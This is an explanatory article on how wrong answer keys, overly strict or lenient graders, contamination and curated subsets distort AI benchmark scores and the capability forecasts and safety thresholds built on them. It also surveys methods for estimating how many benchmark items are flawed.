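# How Errors and Filtering in AI Benchmarks Distort Capability Forecasts

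## What counts as a benchmark error, and how scores become forecasts

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Researchers often run the same benchmark on new models for years, so its scores form a time series that forecasters extend to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Companies and regulators also use the scores to decide which models need extra safeguards. These uses depend on the assumption that a model that fails a question could not do what the question required. That assumption is false for some questions because the question itself or its scoring is broken.

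One such question is pylint-4551. It belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects that OpenAI published in August 2024. A user of pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, had complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes that mark a variable as, say, text or a number. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. A model receives this complaint and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write the repair without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the line in which the tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the human repair introduced and the complaint never mentions. A model that writes a working repair but names its function differently fails, because Python stops with an import error before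 running any of the checks in the test file.

### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, scored pass or fail. The answer key is what the benchmark's makers recorded as correct, which may be a number, a letter or a worked solution. The grader is whatever determines whether a model's work passes. It can be a line of code that checks for an identical string, a suite of tests (as in pylint-4551), another language model or a human expert.

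The pass rate is the share of items that a model passes. Models answer differently from one run to the next, so careful evaluators average over several attempts. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the success rate of a single attempt from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Since pass@k rises with k, a forecaster learns little from comparing a pass@4 score from one year with a single-attempt score from the year before.

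A benchmark version is the exact set of items, keys and graders behind a score. Makers revise benchmarks, often without changing the name. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as separate benchmarks in *Included benchmarks*. Scores on the same version also depend on how it is run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the set-up of the machines alone can move coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models.

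### How items go wrong

A benchmark item is flawed if its score does not show whether the model did the task. The flaw can produce a false failure, where the benchmark marks correct work as wrong, or a false pass, where it marks wrong or incomplete work as correct. The cause of the flaw largely determines which is more likely.

A label error is a wrong answer key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had experts check suspicious items in nine benchmarks. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they found an item whose keyed answer was that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise, when in fact it rises. A model that answers this item correctly gets a false failure, and a model that answers incorrectly may get a false pass, so label errors hurt good models more than bad ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*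 (2026) traces some label errors to older datasets from which benchmark makers had copied items. Such copying is common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused material from earlier ones.

An ambiguous question has more than one sensible reading, but the answer key accepts only one. This mostly produces false failures, though occasionally a model passes by mistake. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, includes a request in heavy slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, in the technology business. The item is meant to test whether a model will write an ethnic stereotype. Truong and colleagues note that models did better when they misunderstood the request and wrote about an actual bird.

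Graders that are too strict produce only false failures. One grader in the same study accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for which physicists audited six benchmarks, reports a grader that gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), an exact-match grader rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, roughly that the reference text should appear somewhere in the answer, cut the false failures to 19 but produced two false passes. Exact matching is still the usual choice, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use it for at least part of their scoring.

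A grader that is too lenient produces false passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from τ-bench, which puts a model in the role of an airline's service agent. Some customers make impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the ticket unchanged, so the grader passes it. This agent scored 38%, higher than one built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time. Coding benchmarks also produce false passes when their tests miss a case that the code gets wrong.

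It is debatable whether the fault in pylint-4551 lies in the question or the tests. Its makers could have repaired it by adding the function name to the complaint or by rewriting the tests so that the name does not matter. OpenAI blames the tests, which it calls too narrow. Ansari and colleagues would probably blame the question, since they count a missing assumption as a fault in the benchmark and speak of grader errors only where the question is well posed. Counts of "grader errors" from different audits (systematic checks of a benchmark's items after release) are therefore hard to compare. The effect on the score is easier to agree on. If 10 items in 100 reject every correct answer, a perfect solver gets 90%, which is the benchmark's score ceiling. False passes raise scores instead, and on τ-bench an agent could score 38% by doing nothing.

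### Removing, correcting and selecting

Auditors who find flawed items can remove them and score the rest, or correct them by changing the answer key, the wording or the grader. Selection instead keeps a subset chosen for quality, difficulty or agreement among reviewers, and the items left out need not be flawed. Projects often combine these methods. *HLE-Verified* (2026) divides Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions, into 668 that reviewers verified as they stood, 1,143 that they revised, and 689 that they set aside as uncertain.

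All three can raise a score, but for different reasons. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, for example, experts corrected 29 of the 50 condensed matter questions in CMT-Benchmark, dropped one and kept the same grader. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Because only one question was dropped, most of that rise reflects faults in the original questions and answer keys.

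On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the same model showed a similar-looking rise, from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and the auditors had examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in an earlier run. If the 86 excluded questions had contributed no passes to the original score, dividing the same number of passes by 116 instead of 202 would raise it to about 82%. The excluded questions may well have been defective, and the new score may be closer to the truth. But an audit designed this way cannot find flawed questions that the model happened to pass, so it can only push the score up.

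Filtering out flawed items can also change what a benchmark measures. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark for flaws, and it kept 500. Keeping only 29% of the items can leave an easier or narrower set, in which case a higher score partly reflects the change in items. Corrections can also coincide with other changes. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results from code, rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher fixed grading and task errors and gave the model a less restrictive software set-up. Those two scores do not show how much of the gain came from the fixes.

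### Problems that repairing items does not solve

Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data, can inflate scores even on sound items. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human-written fix, or specific wording of the problem, for some items in SWE-bench Verified. Contamination can also hide flaws in an item. The tests for the item django-14725 require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task does not explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes while working on the problem. An item that is nearly impossible without such knowledge then counts as a pass.

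Auditing a benchmark's items does not ensure that it measures the right skill, a property psychologists call construct validity. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark made from them could have a flawless answer key and still provide little evidence of how models handle large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

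### From a series of scores to a forecast

In an invented example, the best model on a benchmark passes 12% of items in the first year of testing (year 0), and the record then climbs to 27%, 50% and 73%. The table shows two ways of extending these scores.

| Year | Best score | Log-odds | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | −2.0 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | −1.0 | 30% | 27% |
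| 2 | 50% | 0.0 | 51% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 1.0 | 71% | 73% |
| 4 | forecast | 2.0 | 92% | 88% |
| 5 | forecast | 3.0 | 113% | 95% |

A straight line fitted to the past scores stays within about three points of them but predicts that the best model will pass 113% of the items in year 5. An S-curve starts slowly, rises fastest in the middle and flattens out below 100%, so it never predicts an impossible score. Forecasters usually fit one by converting each pass rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. On this scale the S-curve becomes a straight line, which in this series gains 1.0 a year. They then extend the line to a future value x and convert it back to a pass rate with p = 1/(1+e^(−x)). A score of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, which this series reaches early in the fifth year of testing.

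Converting scores to log-odds also magnifies differences near the top. Going from 90% to 95% is as big a step in log-odds as going from 50% to 68%. A few flawed items that hardly matter at mid-range can therefore make progress appear to slow sharply when scores are high.

Actual forecasts use much the same method. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* keeps only scores from models that were plausibly the best at the time, rescales them so that random guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and fits an S-curve against the date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to each of 14 benchmarks and uses a statistical criterion to choose among them. Epoch AI acknowledges that label errors may make a perfect score unreachable, but expects little effect on the fit because most of its data points lie below any such ceiling. That is reasonable for a series like the invented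 one, which ends at 73%, but less so for a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI looked for faulty tests.

A benchmark is of little use to forecasters once it is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point at which the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the scores have bunched together but are not near the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which flaws in the benchmark can cause. It found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Its index divides the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²), so values near 1 mean strong saturation. By this formula, five models between 79% and 81% on a 500-item benchmark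 get about 0.97. Because the index uses the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, it gives the same value whether the remaining fifth of the items is very hard or broken.

Pass rates cannot keep doubling, so forecasts that use a doubling time need a quantity without an upper limit. The best known is the time horizon, which is how long people take to complete the tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12·ln 2/ln g months. Epoch AI cites growth of 3.3 times a year, which gives a doubling time of about seven months. The choice of curve is again open to dispute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits an exponential to time horizons but acknowledges that the early part of an S-curve looks much the same. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gets a closer fit with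 S-curves, but it uses more adjustable parameters, which make a close fit easier to get.

Another way around saturation is to join many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this and extrapolates to a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Joining benchmarks extends the range of difficulty but does not remove their flawed items.

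### Scores and safety commitments

Developers tie safety commitments to these measurements. In a threshold commitment, a company names a dangerous level of capability in advance and promises to add safeguards, or to hold a model back, once a model reaches it. To check this, the company may use a rule-out test, in which a score below a set bar counts as evidence that the capability is absent. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting the coding abilities that SWE-bench Verified was meant to measure as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Regulators use scores too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The direction of an error matters a great deal in these decisions, because false passes may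 lead a company to spend money and time on safeguards too early, whereas false failures can make a dangerous model look safe. The question is how far flawed items and the repairs made to them shift the scores, and whether the shift is large enough to change a forecast or a safety decision.

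## Estimating how many items are wrong

The size of the shift depends first on how many items are flawed, and for most benchmarks nobody has checked every item. Because benchmarks can be large (MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects), auditors usually flag suspicious items and have people check only those. This misses flawed items that do not look suspicious, so the audit needs a further step to estimate the error rate.

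### Confident learning

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first systematic count of wrong labels across many benchmarks. It used a method called confident learning to search ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, in which every example has a label such as "tiger" or "cheetah".

The method starts with a classifier, a model that gives each image a probability for every possible label. The classifier must not have trained on the label under test, or it could reproduce that label. The method compares the classifier's predictions with the recorded labels across the whole set to estimate how often, for example, a true tiger is labelled "cheetah". Adding up all such mismatches gives the estimated share of wrong labels, ρ. The method then ranks the n images by margin, the probability of the recorded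 label minus the probability of the most likely other label. If an image labelled "cheetah" gets 5% for cheetah and 90% for tiger, its margin is −0.85. Human reviewers then check the ρ·n images with the lowest margins.

Five crowd workers looked at each of these images, and Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three endorsed the recorded label. For the two largest sets, workers saw only a sample of the candidates. On average across the ten sets, workers confirmed 51% of the candidates as errors. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 candidates, so at least 5.8% of the set's 50,000 images were mislabeled by this count. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles, and averaged 3.3%.

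Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on ImageNet as a whole, but the ranking nearly reversed on the images where reviewers had agreed on a different label. On these images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. The selection method may also have contributed, because they used predictions from ResNet-50, a model from the same family as ResNet-18, to pick out the images and suggest replacement labels. ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels. These images made up only 2.9% of the test set, too few to affect the overall ranking. When a simulation raised their share to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50.

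### Expert rechecks of language-model benchmarks

Confident learning relies on a fixed set of categories that labellers confuse in regular ways. Exam questions have no such categories, since answer B to one question is unrelated to answer B to the next. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), by Gema, Leang and colleagues, used human reviewers from the start. Fourteen experts rechecked 3,000 MMLU questions, 100 from each of 30 subjects, and recorded whether each question had a wrong answer in the key, was unclear or had some other fault. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, later grew to 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects.

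*Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that experts found errors in more than 9% of the questions they sampled. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of its sampled questions, including a wrong answer key in 30% and an unclear question in 15%. The sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones, but the paper also used stratified sampling, which weights each group by its share of the benchmark, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some models matched the original key even on faulty questions, which may mean that they had memorised the benchmark.

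The experts checked questions drawn at random within each subject, so their count does not depend on anyone's ability to guess which items are suspicious. However, it misses items whose grader would reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, because a reviewer who sees only the question and the key cannot detect this problem.

That omission matters on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues used disagreements among models to find doubtful questions and published a corrected version, GSM8K-Platinum. Its labels mark 88 of the 997 questions that Truong and colleagues studied as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. An expert working for Truong and colleagues then found 16 more. They also report that the revision moved DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from third-lowest to second place. GSM8K is saturated, so small differences in score can move a model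 a long way in the ranking.

When Truong and colleagues examined model answers to the first 100 GSM8K questions, they judged about 30 of the questions invalid. For about 28 of these, the only problem was the grader. It took the last number in a response as the answer, so it could not match "3 PM" to "15:00", and it went wrong whenever a model finished by restating a figure from the question. The 30% error rate therefore applies to GSM8K as run by Stanford's HELM evaluation suite. Another suite with a better grader would have had far fewer flawed items on the same questions. Correcting a series of scores requires knowing which grader produced them.

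### What response patterns reveal

Once many models have taken a benchmark, the record of which models passed which items contains clues about the items. Educational testers have long used item response theory to analyze such records. It assigns each test taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and fits both to the passes and failures. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, an AI model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty z with probability 1/(1+e^(−(θ−z))), so a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. This is the same S-curve that forecasters fit to benchmark scores, with ability in place of the date.

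Truong and colleagues prove that if the Rasch model holds, passes on any two items must be positively correlated, because higher ability raises the chance of passing both. An item that strong models fail and weak ones pass breaks this rule. A wrong answer key is one likely cause, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong. For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues computed every item's average correlation with the other items and sent the 50 most anomalous to reviewers. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the method did best, they confirmed flaws in 84% of the items they were sent.

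A sound item can also have a negative correlation. The rule is based on the assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability, but models that do badly on the other items can do well on one that draws on a different skill. Telling these items from broken ones requires human judgement.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a more flexible curve with four parameters for each item:

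P = c + (d − c) · 1/(1+e^(−a(θ−b)))

Here b is the difficulty and a sets how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The parameter c is the pass rate of a very weak model, about 25% for guessing among four options, and d is the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong one. The value of d should be close to 1 if the key is right and close to 0 if it is wrong, in which case the pass rate falls as ability rises. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a model two units above average ability passes 91% of the time when d is 1 and 3% of the time when d is 0. A hard item with a correct key differs from both of these cases because its pass rate is low for most models but rises for the strongest ones.

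The method fits each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flags the item if the second fit explains the responses better. Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer applied it to 114 models and seven benchmarks. It flagged 874 of the 19,164 items that remained after filtering. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 classified the items by weighing assessments from several strong models, because reviewing some 20,000 items by hand was impractical.

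Fewer than 1% of the multiple-choice mathematics items were flagged, compared with 32% of the hardest chat items in RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that rate other models' answers. RM-Bench pairs a good answer with one containing a deliberately inserted error. In many pairs, the good answer was very short and the other was detailed, so the detailed answer could be better overall despite its error. An average error rate across AI benchmarks is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in any particular one.

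Researchers can also use the same records to identify a model that has learned a benchmark's mistakes. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the recorded answer on 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for its peers. The response data are not enough to tell whether the model had seen the benchmark or its developers had tuned it too closely to that kind of test.

Both methods need a large and varied set of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and found that fewer models made the flags less accurate. A new and expensive benchmark rarely has results from that many models. Response patterns also provide no information about an item on which every model gives the same answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* dropped 1,685 such items before fitting its curves.

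### When every model disagrees with the key

Some of those unanimous items are worth checking because every model's answer differs from the recorded one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted on 1 December 2026. They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key.

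The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and Yue and Vance could not settle the other six. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an answer that was neither the key's nor the models'. A typical question asked what happens to the American economy when somebody imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both net exports and GDP fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

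MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the 69 disputes, and the study identified 29 new wrong keys. The method needs far fewer models than item response theory does, and at least 91% of its flags were right. That precision depends on the models knowing the material well enough for their agreement to be evidence of the correct answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used a similar screen with only three models and found 134 disputed questions among the 1,500 in MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. It calls them candidates because no people checked them.

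### From flagged items to a total

High precision makes a method efficient, but it does not show how many flawed items the method missed. The table gives the share missed in three audits that allow an estimate. The figures for ImageNet and item response theory are calculated here from the published error rates and the sizes of the flagged and unflagged groups.

| Method | Flagged items that were flawed | Flawed items missed |
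|---|---|---|
| Confident learning on ImageNet (Northcutt and colleagues) | 41% | about 76% |
| Four-parameter curves (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*) | 81% | about 44% |
| Unanimous disagreement on MMLU (Yue and Vance) | at least 91% | 60% |

A fourth comparison, in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), tested several automatic signals on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which MMLU-Redux had marked as flawed. The signals found between two and four of the nine. Even the most precise methods can therefore leave around half of the flawed items uncounted, so an error rate based only on confirmed flags is a lower bound.

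Applying the error rate among suspicious items to the whole benchmark overestimates how many items are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. It counted an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten had given it. Of the questions that every model failed, 53% had disputed answers, compared with 13% of all questions.

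The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged items as well. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a detection method flags 100 of them. Reviewers check all 100 and find 60 flawed. They then draw 100 at random from the 900 unflagged items and find 4 flawed. The estimated total is

60 + 900 × 4/100 = 96,

or 9.6% of the benchmark. The flags alone would have given 6%, and extending their error rate to all the items would have given 60%.

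The count of 60 has no sampling error, so all the sampling uncertainty comes from the rate of 4 in 100 among unflagged items. A 95% Wilson interval, which suits small counts, runs from 1.6% to 9.8% for that rate. Multiplying by 900 and adding 60 gives a range of about 74 to 149 flawed items. This range is wide, and any extra effort should go into checking more unflagged items. If reviewers checked 400 of them and found the same 4%, the range would narrow to about 82 to 118, and correcting for having seen nearly half the group would narrow it further. Even a sample of 100 with no flaws would be compatible with about 27 flawed items among the 900.

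Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged group, because most of its items are sound. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of flawed items but also mark 2% of sound ones as flawed. If the true share of flawed items is p, they will report a share of 0.9p + 0.02(1−p). Setting this equal to the observed 4% gives p = 2.3%, so the 900 unflagged items contain about 20 flawed ones, compared with an uncorrected estimate of 36. Auditors can measure both reviewer rates by mixing in items they already know to be flawed or sound.

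Northcutt and colleagues ran such a check on ImageNet. Experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, spread evenly over the classes, and spent about 13 times as long on each as the crowd workers had. At least two experts reviewed each image. They initially agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, most of the errors were in unflagged images, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. Weighting the experts' two error rates by group size gives about 19%.

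More than half of the errors in the unflagged group were images for which the recorded label and another label were both correct, such as a photograph of two objects. Excluding these images lowers the weighted estimate from 19% to about 9%. The distinction matters when correcting scores, because a perfect solver fails every item with a wrong answer key but may pass many of the items with two correct answers. Auditors who report a single error rate should therefore state how much of it comes from each kind of error.

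The overlap between two separate audits of the same benchmark gives another estimate of how many answer keys are wrong. Yue and Vance's questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and unanimous disagreement found 34 of these, or 40%. If it found the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it found imply about 158 in the 5,406 questions, or 2.9%. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 125 to 210. The true number is probably higher, because blatant mistakes are easier for both experts and models to notice, which inflates the overlap. The estimate is lower than the 6.49% from *Are We Done with MMLU?* because it covers only wrong keys, while the older figure includes unclear questions.

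### Shared mistakes among models used as auditors

A common objection to these audits is that AI models learn from similar data and make similar mistakes, so agreement among twelve of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one. Research largely supports the premise that their mistakes are similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two AI judges. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges, n/(1+(n−1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. Ten judges then count as about 3.5, the figure the paper reports. Twelve would count as 3.6, and no number of judges would count as more than 4.8. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

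Choosing an auditor from another developer may not help much. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger of two judges from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than the two Qwen judges did. This was the opposite of the paper's hypothesis. The experiment was small and focused on fact-checking, but its result fits the findings on frontier judges.

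Measured error correlations can be too high because they depend on the benchmark's answer key, which may be wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, when two models were both marked wrong, they had picked the same option in 64–74% of cases, against 26–27% expected by chance. Some of these shared answers may be correct answers to wrongly keyed questions, which are the questions an audit is meant to find.

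Shared mistakes do less damage when models only select items and people judge them. A shared mistake on a sound item then wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't change the count. Yue and Vance's result is reassuring on this point, since the original key was never right in the 63 cases they resolved. Shared mistakes still hide some flawed items. If a wrong key reflects a popular misconception, the models may repeat it and pass the item. Checking disputed items won't reveal that error, but checking a random sample that includes items the models passed can.

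The objection is stronger when a model also judges whether items are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, human review of the top flagged items showed that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged the recorded answer correct when the question had no single best answer. If it did the same among the unflagged items, the reported 3% is too low. Removing GPT-5.4 from the set of 114 models left the ranking of suspicious items almost unchanged, but this does not rule out a bias that the other models share with it.

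*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, shows how to reduce some of these problems. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models had failed, and a random 60 that all twelve had passed. The auditor saw the questions in shuffled order, without their group or the models' answers, and had to choose its own answer before rating the answer key. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. The published counts imply that at most six of the flagged questions were among the 60 that all the models had passed. Hiding the models' answers keeps the auditor from copying them, but it can't remove a misconception that the auditor shares with them. The study released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

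Agreement among models is also less reliable on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, their answer contradicted the benchmark's key 13% of the time on MedQA, which draws on professional medical exams, and 79% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of these answers may have been right and the key wrong, but faulty keys are unlikely to explain most of the 79%. The success of unanimous disagreement with the key on MMLU, which is easy for frontier models, is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on the difficult benchmarks forecasters now depend on.

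In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Documents that contradicted the agreed answer overturned 14–27% of wrong verdicts and only 3–6% of correct ones. An auditor that looks up evidence on each item can therefore correct some shared mistakes, but about three-quarters or more of the wrong verdicts in these tests remained, and only a reviewer with independent knowledge of the subject could have caught them.

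## Judging what a curated subset measures

A curated subset is the part of a benchmark that remains after filtering. A filter usually removes some sound items along with flawed ones, and if those sound items are harder than average, the subset is easier than the original. Forecasters may overlook this and treat the subset as a more accurate version of the same benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 20 of which are impossible to pass because they are flawed. A model passes 90% of the 40 easy items and 30% of the 40 hard ones, so it scores 48%. Removing only the flawed items would raise its score to 60%. A filter that also removes half of the hard items raises it to 70%. Of the 22-point rise, 12 points come from removing errors and 10 from the easier mix, but a forecaster can't work out this split from the two scores alone. A forecaster who put both scores on one trend line would count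 all 22 points as progress.

How much the mix changes depends on how the makers chose the items. They may review items for quality, keep those that models fail, or keep those experts agree on.

### Quality review in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 problems drawn at random from SWE-bench, the older and larger benchmark. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 for vagueness in its description and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three rated either fault 2 or 3, or if a reviewer reported another major fault. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total.

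A rule that lets any one reviewer remove a problem catches most flawed problems but also discards many sound ones. If three independent reviewers each notice 70% of flawed problems and wrongly flag 15% of sound ones, the rule misses about 3% of the flawed problems and removes about 39% of the sound ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter probably removed too many problems, but accepted this to be more confident in those that remained.

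The filter removed a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. Reviewers estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each of the 1,699 original problems, and put 22.2% of them, about 377, at an hour or more. About 539 problems of all lengths passed the review. OpenAI reduced these to 500 by keeping as many of the long ones as it could and choosing the rest at random, but the final set has only 45 problems rated at more than an hour. About 12% of the long problems therefore passed, compared with about 37% of the short ones. This is probably because a large change to a program leaves more room for a vague description or a test that depends on one programmer's choices.

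GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Both scores used Agentless, the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried (a scaffold is the software through which a model reads and edits code). The smaller share of long problems in Verified explains little of this rise. Its effect would be largest if GPT-4o had failed every long problem. GPT-4o would then have passed 20.6% of the short ones, and raising their share from 77.8% to 91% would lift its overall score only to 18.7%, which accounts for 2.7 of the 17.2 points. A shift from moderately short to very short problems could explain more of the rise.

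OpenAI tested more directly whether the filter had only made the benchmark easier by comparing scores within each band of estimated time. If it had, scores within a band would have stayed the same, as they roughly did on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset whose makers deliberately chose easier problems. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two shortest, which contain most of the problems.

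This supports OpenAI's view that the filter removed many impossible problems, but it doesn't show that the removed problems were all impossible. If the 500 are typical of the problems that survived, the published scores imply that GPT-4o passed about 8% of the removed ones. If it had passed none of them, it would have scored about 50% on the rest. OpenAI also introduced a more reliable way of running the tests with the new benchmark, which may have contributed to the rise.

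Estimated time is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. OpenAI told reviewers to estimate the time as if the problem had no faults, so a confusingly described five-line repair could fall into the same time band as a perfectly described one. Removing the confusing one raises the average score within the band. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that engineers often have to work from unclear requests, and that the review removed problems that an engineer might have solved with more context. SWE-bench Verified therefore mostly measures how well models make small, clearly described repairs, and a high score is weaker evidence about the rest of an engineer's work.

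### Why failed items contain more errors

Some benchmark makers keep only the items that models fail, because items that every model passes don't show which models are better. Auditors often select items the same way to save effort. This selection raises the share of flawed items, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the increase.

Let f be the share of flawed items in a benchmark and s the share of sound items that a model solves. Assume that no model passes a flawed item. The model then fails all the flawed items and a share 1−s of the sound ones, so the probability that a failed item is flawed is

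P(flawed | failed) = f / (f + (1−f)(1−s)).

If 5% of a benchmark's 1,000 items are flawed, a model that solves 80% of the 950 sound items fails 190 of them, along with the 50 flawed ones. Flawed items make up 21% of its 240 failures. A better model that solves 95% of the sound items fails only about 48 of them, so flawed items make up 51% of its failures.

| Sound items solved | Score | Failed items that are flawed |
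|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

The denominator is the model's overall failure rate, so the share also equals f divided by one minus the score. Even if flawed items stay at 5% of a benchmark for years, they can grow from a tenth of the best model's failures to most of them as scores rise.

The effect is a little weaker if models pass some flawed items. If they pass 15% of them, for example, the share falls from 21% to 18% for models that solve 80% of the sound items, and from 51% to 47% for models that solve 95%.

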